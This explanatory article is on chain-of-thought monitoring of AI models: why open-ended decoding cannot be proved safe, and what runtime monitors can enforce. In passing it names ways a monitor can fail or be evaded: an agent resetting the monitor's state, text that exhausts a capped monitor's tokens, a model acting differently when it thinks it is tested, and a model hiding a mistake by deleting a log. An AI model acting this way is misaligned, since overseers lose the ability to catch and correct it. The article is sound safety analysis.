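# Chain-of-thought monitoring as a runtime substitute for proving the safety of open-ended decoding

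## Why can a reasoning model not simply be proved safe before release?

Chain-of-thought monitoring supervises an AI language model while it works. Many current models generate intermediate text, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads this text as it appears and raises an alarm or stops the run if the text suggests something harmful.

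Engineers of safety-critical software can sometimes go beyond monitoring a program and prove, before release, that every possible run has some property, such as never writing outside the program's own memory. This is called static verification. No general method can deliver such a proof for a model that may reason for any length of time. Part of the reason is a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936, but it applies to an idealised model with unlimited memory. For real models, the obstacle is the size of the problem.

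### One pass through the network

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all large models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer receives one list of numbers per token, combines information across tokens through an operation called attention, and passes lists of the same size to the next layer. A forward pass runs the input through the whole stack once and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software then picks the next token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

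To get more than one token, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, over and over. This is decoding, and it is open-ended if nobody has fixed a limit on the number of tokens in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the network as a function f from a text to its next token, and decoding as

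f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

Here x is the input, the dot joins two texts end to end, and fᵏ(x) is the whole text after k steps. The chain of thought is the text the model adds this way before its answer.

The number of layers is the same for every input, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. Theorists compare computations with a fixed number of layers to circuits, which are loop-free diagrams of logic gates. A circuit's depth is its longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ). Each gate computes NOT, AND, OR or a majority vote over any number of inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that one forward pass falls within TC⁰, provided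 that the numbers inside the network have a length in bits proportional to log n. The proof replaces every operation in every layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. The circuits for attention use majority gates to compute averages over many positions.

TC⁰ is a rather small class. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and the input is a long list of swaps. Following the ball is easy if you take the swaps one at a time, but no one knows how to do it with circuits whose depth stays constant as the list grows, and most theorists believe it can't be done. They believe the same about deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph. Neither limit has been proved, and all such limits on a single pass rest on the assumption that certain complexity classes differ.

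### What the loop adds

Decoding removes the limit because the model can use its text as memory and run many forward passes in sequence, which gives it the depth that one pass lacks. In the cups example, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass has to work out only one swap.

How much this gains depends on how many steps the model may take. If the number of steps is proportional to log n, it gains almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such a decoder stays within L, the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter bound, which is again TC⁰. There are only polynomially many possible chains of this length, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel, comparing each token with what the network would have produced, and keep the chain that matches.

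A number of steps proportional to n makes a real difference. It suffices for the cups, and for every regular language, meaning every yes-or-no question about a text that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can settle in one reading. There is a ceiling here too: a decoder with linearly many steps can solve nothing that needs more than a linear amount of memory. With polynomially many steps the match is exact. The decoder can then solve all the problems in P, the class of those solvable in polynomial time, and no others. Both results come out of inclusions that Merrill and Sabharwal prove for t(n) decoding steps, the second of which leaves out logarithmic factors:

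TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

With t steps of reasoning, the decoder can do anything a conventional machine does in t steps. It cannot solve a problem that needs much more than t cells of memory or much more than t² + n² steps on a conventional machine. If t(n) is a polynomial, so is t(n)² + n², which keeps the decoder inside P.

A decoder with no limit on its number of steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules, a current state, and a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. By the Church–Turing thesis, for anything a computer can compute, there is a Turing machine that can compute it.

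A Turing machine overwrites its tape, so the simulation has to work around the fact that a decoder can only add to its text. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it does this. Each new token records the machine's state, the symbol just written and the direction the head has moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the network adds up all the recorded moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place, and copies the symbol written there. Attention is well suited to both the sum and the search. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces the technique to work by Pérez and colleagues in 2021.

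The proofs depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that numerical precision can grow during the run. After t(n) steps, the numbers inside the network need about log(n + t(n)) bits, times a constant. A run a thousand times longer needs only about ten more bits, times the same constant, but no fixed number of bits is enough for an endless run. The second assumption is that the context window, the stretch of text the network can take in at once, grows with the run, so that every pass can look back at every earlier token. The early proofs also assumed an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the best-matching positions. That assumption matters less now, since *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax attention, the kind that deployed models use.

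### A halting problem inside every prompt

The results so far allow a different network for each problem, but a developer has one network and many prompts. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case. It constructs a single transformer of finite size, Γ, that can compute every computable function if given the right prompt. For each function there is a prompt such that Γ, given this prompt followed by an input, generates a finite chain of thought that gives the function's value for that input.

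The prompt is in effect a program for a machine with two tapes, written as a list of simple instructions: move a head left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a given bit, or halt. Γ executes the list and records each step in its chain of thought. The overhead is small, at most about t·log t tokens for a computation of t steps. Γ uses greedy decoding and stops generating only when it produces a special stop token, which may never happen.

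Even a safety property as simple as "a certain forbidden token never appears" is enough to turn a question about safety into one that Turing proved unanswerable in general.

1. Suppose that someone has a verifier V. Given any prompt for Γ, V always finishes, and correctly reports whether Γ will ever generate the forbidden token.
2. Take any program P and any input x. The question is whether P, started on x, eventually halts or runs forever.
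3. Translate P into Γ's instruction list and append x. The translation is mechanical, and nobody has to run P to carry it out.
4. Given this prompt, Γ works through P instruction by instruction. If P halts on x, Γ reaches the halt instruction and generates the stop token. If P runs forever, so does Γ, and the stop token never comes. Let the stop token be the forbidden one.
5. Hand the prompt to V. Its verdict on the token is also a verdict on whether P halts on x.

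V would therefore solve the halting problem for all programs and inputs, which no procedure can do. Turing's argument starts by supposing that a procedure H can always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, H's output is therefore wrong in both cases, so neither H nor V can exist.

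The same argument applies to tokens more dangerous than a stop token. A small change to Γ makes it generate another token, which could be the one that sends a payment, just before it stops and at no other time.

The conclusion concerns the whole infinite family of prompts. For any single prompt, the question has a yes or no answer, and someone may well find it. A blanket guarantee that no prompt leads Γ to the forbidden token is impossible. Γ can run any program, and some programs halt, so some prompts produce the token. A developer wants a way to tell the bad prompts from the good ones, which V was supposed to provide.

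If a prompt leads to the forbidden token, running the model for long enough will reveal it, but if it does not, no amount of waiting can confirm this, because the token might always come one step later. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state formally that an algorithm can list all the programs that perform a harmful action, but no algorithm can list all the safe ones. This is why it remains possible to stop a run at the moment of violation even where safety cannot be proved in advance.

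The reduction relies on greedy decoding, but deployed models usually sample. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that transformers with a chain of thought can simulate probabilistic Turing machines, which choose some of their moves at random, so randomness does not make the model any weaker. But the usual softmax output layer gives every token a nonzero probability at every step. The forbidden token can therefore always appear, and a sensible safety property has to set a threshold on its probability. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) contains one such problem, which also caps the length: deciding whether any prompt from a given set makes the network emit a leak token within H generated tokens with a probability above one half.

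### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this limit from the forbidden token to almost every other property of program behavior. If a property concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem covers much of what verification engineers care about, and *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) names memory safety, program equivalence and whether a program can ever reach a given point.

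The original theorem is about the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning anything. Amer and colleagues therefore prove a version for actions, using the same method as the halting argument. Given a program Q that performs the forbidden action and any computation C, they construct a new program that first runs C without taking any outside action and then, if C halts, behaves like Q. The new program is harmful if C halts and does nothing if C runs forever, so a procedure that could sort harmful programs from harmless ones could also determine which computations halt.

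The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a banned phrase, or to properties with a fixed step limit. For example, whether a program performs a given action within its first million steps is decidable, because one can run it for a million steps and check.

### What one can still prove

These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer in every case, but they leave open the possibility of a proof about a particular system. Amer and colleagues give the example of operating-system kernels that have full correctness proofs, although no algorithm decides the correctness of arbitrary programs. Those kernels' developers wrote them so that a proof would be possible, whereas a language model's weights come out of training and are not designed that way. This is a serious practical obstacle to proving a model safe, but it is not a consequence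 of Rice's theorem.

A verifier may also give up on some cases. It can be sound, meaning that it never passes an unsafe program, as long as it also turns away some safe ones. The cheapest sound verifier rejects everything. Better ones accept a useful class and raise false alarms elsewhere, and for an undecidable property there will always be infinitely many false alarms. How often they come up in practice is a separate matter, on which the theorems are silent. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed probability distribution over outputs, some filter blocks every forbidden output and still blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes. (No single algorithm can construct all these filters, and an adversary does not draw from a fixed distribution.)

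Verification can also answer narrower questions. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a deterministic verifier that checks a particular language model's possible responses to a particular prompt against a stated requirement, and measures the compute this takes in forward passes. This is still far from a guarantee for all prompts.

A safety proof needs an exactly stated property, such as "this token never appears." "The model never deceives its user" is not exact enough to prove. Even a perfect proof would leave open whether the stated property was the right one to require.

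### Real windows are finite

The most basic objection to the halting argument is that no real model has unlimited memory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context window of 1,000 tokens can hold (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts. If the model sees nothing except its window, these texts are all the states it can be in. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses the same observation to describe a language model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens as a random process that moves among roughly Tᴷ states.

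Halting is decidable for a system with finitely many states. Under greedy decoding, the next token depends only on the text in the window, so once the same text fills the window twice, the run will loop forever. The verifier can run the model until it produces the forbidden token, stops, or repeats a window, one of which must happen within about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps. So the procedure that Turing's theorem rules out for Γ does exist for every real model with a fixed window.

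Checking every possible context window is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible windows of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had examined 10¹⁸ windows per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them. For windows of 256,000 tokens, the count is 10 to the power of 1,280,000.

Verification methods often avoid checking states one by one, but the known complexity results for transformers are not encouraging. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether there is any input that a given transformer accepts, using transformers that only accept or reject an input and do no decoding. The problem is undecidable when inputs can be any length, so no verifier can answer it for every network, even for a single pass. Bounding the length makes it decidable but NP-complete or worse, depending on how the bound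 is encoded. Fixed-precision arithmetic, which real hardware uses, also makes it decidable, but in general it is still at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, a class that provably contains problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that determining whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any input, or whether two of them accept the same inputs, requires memory that grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Trained networks may be far from the worst case, but someone would still have to find the structure that makes them easier to verify.

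A reasoning system's theoretical computing power depends on what happens when the text outgrows the model's context window. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most proofs of Turing completeness use a bigger window or finer arithmetic for longer inputs, and so describe a family of models rather than a single model that a company could deploy. They hold the model fixed and vary only how its context is managed. If the software replaces older text with a summary, as several coding assistants do, the system has constant memory and can recognise only regular languages. If the model reads from the front of a string through a sliding window and adds new tokens at the back, the system matches a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the input length. If the model can read from and write to an external store, the system is Turing-complete.

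Li and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. They keep the number of parameters and the precision constant, let only the context window grow, and prove that a window of length s is equivalent to s cells of memory, up to a constant factor. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single finite-precision transformer is not Turing-complete. The two results are consistent because Li and Wang adjust the encoding of token positions as the window grows, while Qiao and colleagues keep everything fixed. Qiao and colleagues also find that the fixed transformer becomes Turing-complete when it runs in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools.

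An ordinary commercial model can run any program when placed in a loop with a string that can grow forever. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) showed this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, using Llama 4, a publicly available model from Meta, and a universal rewriting system with 1,857 rules. Each rule determines which one or two symbols to add to the end of a string, based on the two symbols at the front. An automated search produced a system prompt under which the model carried out every rule correctly, with random sampling switched off. Because the system is universal and has a finite number of rules, testing each one amounts to a proof. The network acts as a lookup table, while the string outside it provides all the unbounded memory. Networks with random, untrained weights can do the same if the symbols are suitably encoded.

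AI agents keep notes in files and call other programs, so the window no longer bounds their state, and the count of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ becomes far too low. The finite-window argument also has a gap for models that write code. Limiting the length of the output does not limit what it does, since a program of a few lines can run forever. For every length limit, a correct filter for harmful programs exists, because it only has to contain a finite list, but Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can construct the filter from the limit. A real disk is finite, so strictly speaking undecidability applies only to an idealised machine with unlimited storage. But one terabyte of storage has 2 to the power of eight trillion possible contents, and a verifier would have to reason about those as well as the window.

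## What can a check at runtime guarantee when proof is impossible?

A proof has to cover every run a model could produce, whereas a monitor checks only what has happened so far in the current run. This check can be easy even where Turing's theorem rules out a proof. Computer scientists worked out what such a monitor can guarantee for ordinary programs, mostly between 2000 and 2012. Their theorems also apply to language models if the monitor uses an exact test, but monitors that read a chain of thought mostly have no exact test for what they are looking for.

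### Safety and liveness

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied what he called execution monitors, mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it if it is about to break a rule. Examples include firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files. In this theory, a run is a finite or infinite sequence of events. The monitor observes a single run, so it can enforce only rules that can be checked on each run separately. It has no information about later events, and the program may stop at any moment, so it cannot allow a violation that later events might correct. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many events.

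Rules that fit these constraints are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Liveness properties require that some good thing remains possible whatever has happened so far, and typically that it happens in the end. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define both formally. Let P be the set of acceptable runs, σ[..i] the first i events of a run σ, and τ a continuation, which may be empty. Then P is

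a safety property if, for every σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ[..i]·τ ∉ P for all τ;

a liveness property if, for every finite σ, there is a τ such that σ·τ ∈ P.

"The model never prints the password" is a safety property, because once the model prints the password, no later token can undo the violation. "The model eventually answers" is a liveness property. No finite observation can refute it, because the answer could still come next, however long the output already is. Every other property of single runs combines one safety property with one liveness property, as in "the model eventually answers and never prints the password."

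Schneider showed that a monitor which can only watch and halt cannot enforce anything other than safety properties. There are also some safety properties it cannot enforce.

### A monitor with two states

Schneider also described the security automaton, a machine that does the enforcing. It has a set of states, one or more of them initial, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and event. The automaton runs alongside the program and, before each step, receives the event that the program is about to cause. If it has a transition for that event, the step goes ahead and the automaton changes state. Otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

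His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A similar rule for an AI agent with access to a file system would forbid it to issue a delete command after reading a secret file, and a monitor needs only two states to enforce this rule.

| State | Agent reads a secret file | Agent issues a delete command | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing secret read (start) | Allow, move to "secret read" | Allow, stay | Allow, stay |
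| Secret read | Allow, stay | No transition: halt | Allow, stay |

Suppose the agent deletes a temporary file, reads a secret file, edits a report and then issues another delete command. The first deletion goes through because the automaton is still in its start state. The read moves the automaton to its other state, and the edit leaves it there. That state has no transition for a delete command, so the monitor halts the run before the second deletion executes.

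Because of the halting problem, no general procedure can determine in advance which agents will break this rule. An agent might run some computation C without touching a file and then, if C halts, read the secret file and issue a delete command. The monitor can enforce the rule without determining whether C halts. While C runs, the automaton stays in its start state. If C halts, the automaton registers the read and the monitor blocks the delete command. If C never halts, the automaton remains in its start state and the agent never deletes anything.

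A developer can build a long policy from short ones by using several automata side by side, because a run must then satisfy all their rules. An automaton may need infinitely many states. For example, a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values requires memory that grows with the run. Schneider expected real security policies to need only modest storage.

### Proof, monitoring and rewriting compared

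*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with static analysis and program rewriting. Static analysis is any check that always finishes before the program starts and returns a yes or a no. Program rewriting alters a program before it runs so that it can no longer break the rule.

Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a checker can simulate 100 steps on each of the finitely many inputs that a program could read in that time. "The program eventually stops" is undecidable, but a static check can still guarantee that every program it accepts eventually stops, by accepting only those that stop within 100 steps and rejecting the rest.

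The relevant class for monitors is the co-recursively enumerable properties. A property is recursively enumerable if some procedure can confirm in finite time every program that has it, though the procedure may run forever on the others. For a co-recursively enumerable property, the procedure instead detects in finite time every program that violates the property, and may run forever on programs that comply. Amer and colleagues found this asymmetry between harmful and safe programs.

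A monitorable rule falls into this class because the monitor's test always finishes when applied to a finite part of a run. If a program can break the rule, applying this test to every finite beginning of every run the program can produce will eventually find a violation.

The proof of the converse uses a different kind of monitor, built from any procedure that exposes violators. While the program runs, the monitor applies this procedure to the program's text, completing i steps by the i-th event, and raises the alarm if the procedure finishes. The monitor eventually separates violators from other programs, but its alarm may be unrelated to what the program has just done and may come long after the damage.

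Hamlen and colleagues show that the safety properties with a computable test, which are the co-recursively enumerable properties, are only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. Schneider, and later Viswanathan, had characterized the enforceable rules as this class. One reason the class is too broad is that a monitor's own response may break the rule. For example, a monitor that can only halt programs cannot enforce "no program may terminate," although that rule belongs to the class.

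The other reason is timing. Imagine a service that lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service gives the resource to someone else. The rule is that a program never uses the resource after sending this signal. To block a false signal, the monitor would have to determine, when the signal is sent, whether any continuation of the run uses the resource again, which is another form of the halting problem. A computable test can flag the later use when it occurs. This test identifies the same programs as violators, so the rule counted as enforceable under the earlier definition. But by then, two programs may be using the resource at once.

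Hamlen and colleagues used program rewriting to find the right class of enforceable rules. A rewriter must always finish, its output must always obey the rule, and it must turn any program that already obeyed the rule into an equivalent program. The rules a monitor can actually enforce are those that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by rewriting. For these rules, a monitor can block bad events before they occur and leave compliant programs alone.

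Rewriting alone can enforce some policies that no monitor can. Suppose an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if a certain hidden file did not exist. A monitor cannot enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behavior with and without the file. A rewriter can change the program so that directory listings leave the file out, without having to determine whether the program would have reacted to it. A developer can do the same for an AI agent by filtering what its tools return.

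| Rule | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if a hidden file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program stops on at least one possible input | No | No | No |

Monitors can enforce every rule that static analysis can, except the rule that rejects all programs, because a monitor could run the analysis as the program loads. But monitors are not always the better choice. Hamlen and colleagues point out that they slow programs down and may discover a violation so late that someone has to undo a half-finished computation.

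### Holding actions back

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues studied a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress the program's actions or insert actions on its behalf. It can withhold a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then perform them all if the series turns out to be acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction.

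This is enough to enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a rule might require every session in which something happens to eventually write an audit entry. A halting monitor never has a violation to stop, because a session without an entry could still write one. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding everything back until the entry appears. The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, where an infinite run is acceptable if and only if infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties. Termination is not a renewal property, because every finite beginning of an endless run is acceptable as a run that has stopped, but the endless run itself breaks the rule.

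A monitor cannot always delay an action until it knows the action is safe. It can hold an agent's file changes in a scratch copy until it approves them, but Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where this fails. If the program needs a reply to continue, the monitor has to let the message be sent, and it cannot recall the message if the program then misuses the reply.

### What the monitor needs and what it leaves open

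A monitor has to receive each event before it takes effect and be able to stop it. Schneider's example of a safety property that fails this condition is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a given number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. The rule becomes enforceable if the limit is set in execution steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps.

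*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives a general condition for when a monitor can enforce a policy, based on dividing events into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but it can't enforce "every request receives a delivery within three time units" because it can't stop time from passing. A language model's decoding software can hold back any token or tool call, but it can't control what a program does on somebody else's server after the agent has launched it.

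The monitor's list of events also has to be complete. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the rule means what it seems to mean only if the automaton recognizes all of them. Deletion is no easier to cover, because an agent can overwrite a file with nothing or write a script that removes it next week. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested formal monitors on recorded attacks against AI agents, concludes that any rule that depends on a run's history requires trustworthy records of where events came from. The agent must also have no access to the monitor's memory, or it could read the secret file and then reset the automaton to its start state.

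Even with all this in place, the monitor provides no information about runs that have not happened. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019), a report on runtime verification, describes this as the field's basic difference from methods that examine all possible executions. A model that has obeyed the delete rule in a million monitored runs may try to break it in the next one. The monitor will block the attempt, but nobody can rule out such an attempt from the record of past runs.

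The monitor also does not certify a run that is still going. In one scheme that Ahrendt and colleagues describe, the verdict on an unfinished run is "true" if every continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "don't know" otherwise. Under the delete rule, an agent that has followed it so far always gets "don't know," because it could still read the secret file and delete something. The verdict stays "don't know" for as long as the agent keeps following the rule, even if the run never ends.

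A token limit replaces "the model eventually answers", a liveness property that no monitor can refute, with "the model answers within N tokens". The second is a safety property, because a run that reaches N tokens without an answer has failed for good. The decoding software can count tokens and stop at N, so every run ends and the monitor can give a final verdict on each one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) for building such a halting constraint into AI systems from the start, since no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

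The limit of N tokens guarantees that the model will stop, but it may not have produced anything useful by then. In principle, the limit also makes the rule provable in advance, but only by checking every possible prompt, which is again infeasible.

A token limit has another benefit for models that only write text. Hamlen and colleagues note that when all runs are finite, an edit automaton can enforce any computable rule by withholding all output until the run ends, then releasing or discarding it. A chatbot with a token limit and no tools can work this way, with the monitor reading the full chain of thought and answer before the user receives anything. The only drawback is the wait. This method doesn't work for an agent that needs responses from the outside world during the run.

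### Rules that compare several runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave that name to requirements on a set of runs rather than on each run separately. Its main example is noninterference, a confidentiality rule that commands from high-clearance users must not affect what low-clearance users can observe. Nobody can check this by looking at one run, because it depends on what the low-clearance users would have observed in another run without those commands.

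Several questions about language models require comparing two runs, such as whether a model behaves the same way when it believes it is being tested and when it doesn't, or whether a hint in the prompt changed its answer. A single chain of thought may contain evidence, for example if the model writes that it is following the hint, but it records only one of the runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) similarly concludes that the guardrails around AI agents, as execution monitors, cannot enforce purpose restrictions that relate several runs.

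A monitor can check such a rule if it can observe more than one run. Clarkson and Schneider define a k-safety property as one whose violation always shows in at most k finite runs. Their example is a secret split into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. A system that outputs one share per run never reveals the secret in a single run, but enough runs together reveal it. They prove that a k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running in parallel. A monitor for ordinary safety properties can therefore check a k-safety property if someone is willing to run k copies of the system.

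A monitor can instead store old runs and compare each new one with them. The basic algorithm that Finkbeiner (2025) describes in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* keeps a separate automaton state for every combination of runs. With a million stored runs, a rule about pairs involves about 500 billion combinations, although a monitor can skip many of them.

Other hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any finite set of observations. Clarkson and Schneider give this example: "The mean response time over all runs is below one second." However slow the system has been so far, enough fast runs could still bring the average down. A rule that a model must refuse fewer than one percent of harmless requests is also impossible to refute this way if it covers all the runs the model will ever have.

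### When the test is a classifier

Exact monitors exist for AI agents, mostly for tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates a developer's rules about the order of actions into logical formulas and constrains the model's output to satisfy them. Agent-C achieved 100 percent conformance on several benchmarks. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each enforcement decision into one query to an automated solver. This works because a safety rule, applied to a finite recorded run, becomes a finite formula that the solver can decide. Schneider's theory covers systems like these, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends it to tool-using agents in general.

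A CoT monitor usually looks for something else, such as reasoning in which the model intends to deceive its user. The theory requires a test that always finishes and gives the correct answer for every finite text. Nobody has such a test for intent, and one may not be possible, since careful readers can disagree about what a passage of reasoning shows. Developers therefore use a classifier, typically another language model that reads the text and returns a score.

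The theorems still apply to the classifier. If its weights are fixed and the threshold is 0.9, "no run continues once its score exceeds 0.9" is a safety property with a computable test, and a monitor can enforce it perfectly. But it isn't the property anyone wanted, because some deceptive reasoning scores below 0.9 and some innocent reasoning scores above it. The theorems don't establish how often either happens. Security researchers want an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that it stops every bad run, and transparent, meaning that it leaves every good run alone. A classifier guarantees neither, and its error rates are known only from measurements on examples. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly describes verification with the help of language models as accessible and scalable but without formal soundness.

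Making the classifier very cautious would recover the guarantee only if someone could prove that it never misses deception. Schneider observes that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, so a classifier that caught all deception but sometimes flagged innocent reasoning would suffice, with false alarms as the only drawback. But proving that it catches all deception means proving a property of a neural network over every possible text, and monitoring was used because such proofs were out of reach.

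Intentions also fit the definition of safety poorly. According to Clarkson and Schneider, the bad thing in a safety property must be observable in finite time and impossible to remedy afterwards. A delete command meets both conditions, but a thought may not. For example, a model can write that it could hide its mistake by deleting the log, then write that this would be dishonest and report the mistake. If the monitor halts the run when the model first mentions deleting the log, it stops a run that would have ended well. If it waits for the delete command, a two-state automaton could do the same job more reliably.

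The chain of thought can give advance notice. In the example of the lent resource, the monitor fails because it cannot tell, at the time of the announcement, whether the program will use the resource again. A model that is about to use it again may have written down its plan. The written plan is evidence, not proof, but it comes early enough to act on and concerns the kind of question for which no exact test exists. It helps only if it appears in the text. According to Hamlen and colleagues, a monitor can fail because it lacks the computing power to recognize a violation or because the relevant events are missing from what it observes. A better classifier helps only with the first kind of failure.

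The monitor's own reasoning also needs a limit. Basin and colleagues' definition of enforceability requires the monitor's check to halt every time. A reasoning model with no limit on its thinking does not meet this condition, and no general procedure can tell in advance which texts will make it run forever. Capping the monitor's tokens restores the condition, but the developer must then decide what happens when it reaches the cap without a verdict. Stopping the run is safe but produces more false alarms. If the run continues, any text that makes the monitor use up its tokens before reaching a verdict will get past it.

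## Must a model write down its reasoning?

A monitor can read a plan only if the model writes it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect that it will. Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing, which they call the necessity to think out loud. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, which they call the propensity. They put more trust in necessity. The propensity could disappear if developers penalize long reasoning during training or if a model notices that someone is reading its reasoning, but a limit on what the network can compute without writing would remain.

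### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A model has to write down part of a long sequential calculation because information inside a transformer can't move from later layers back to earlier ones. The network is like a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. A result can move up to the next layer of its own column or, through attention, to the next layer of a later column. It can return from the top to the bottom only if the decoding software turns it into a token and appends it to the input. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, a 60-layer network has only 60 layers in which to finish it. If the calculation needs more, part of it has to go through the text. This is why Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a working memory.

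A model that reasons silently while it writes something harmless can draw on the internal results of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, but each such transfer uses up a layer. A result from layer 10 of one column enters the next column at layer 11 at the earliest, so the silent calculation ends after 60 layers, however many tokens the model has written. Extra tokens let the network do more steps in parallel, but not more in sequence.

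*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turned this picture into theorems that hold for every transformer, whatever its training. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it, averaged over the inputs. If someone replaces a model's finished chain of thought with filler tokens or a copy of the question before the model answers, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The replacement text does not depend on the chain, so producing it and then the answer takes only a constant number of forward passes. Each pass is a constant-depth circuit, and a constant number of these stacked together still has constant depth.

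For some tasks, the ceiling is no better than guessing. Suppose the model must track all five cups from the earlier example, not just the one with the ball, and each move amounts to an even number of swaps. The cups then have 60 possible arrangements, and working out the final one from a long list of moves is the word problem for the group A₅. The ceiling for this task is 1 in 60, the same as guessing, given the same kind of unproved assumption as other limits on a single pass.

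He and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem, with lists of 8 to 128 moves. The models solved lists of every length with a chain that recorded the arrangement after each move. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had learned to answer directly did well only on short lists, though adding layers let them handle longer lists before failing.

The same researchers erased the chains of open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows how well a model could do on such problems without a chain, so the result shows only that these models depend on theirs. Another model might need less written reasoning.

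### Used text and readable text

The theorems don't require that people can understand the text. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, and the theorems would still hold. Korbak and colleagues therefore combine two claims in what they call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about current models and could stop being true.

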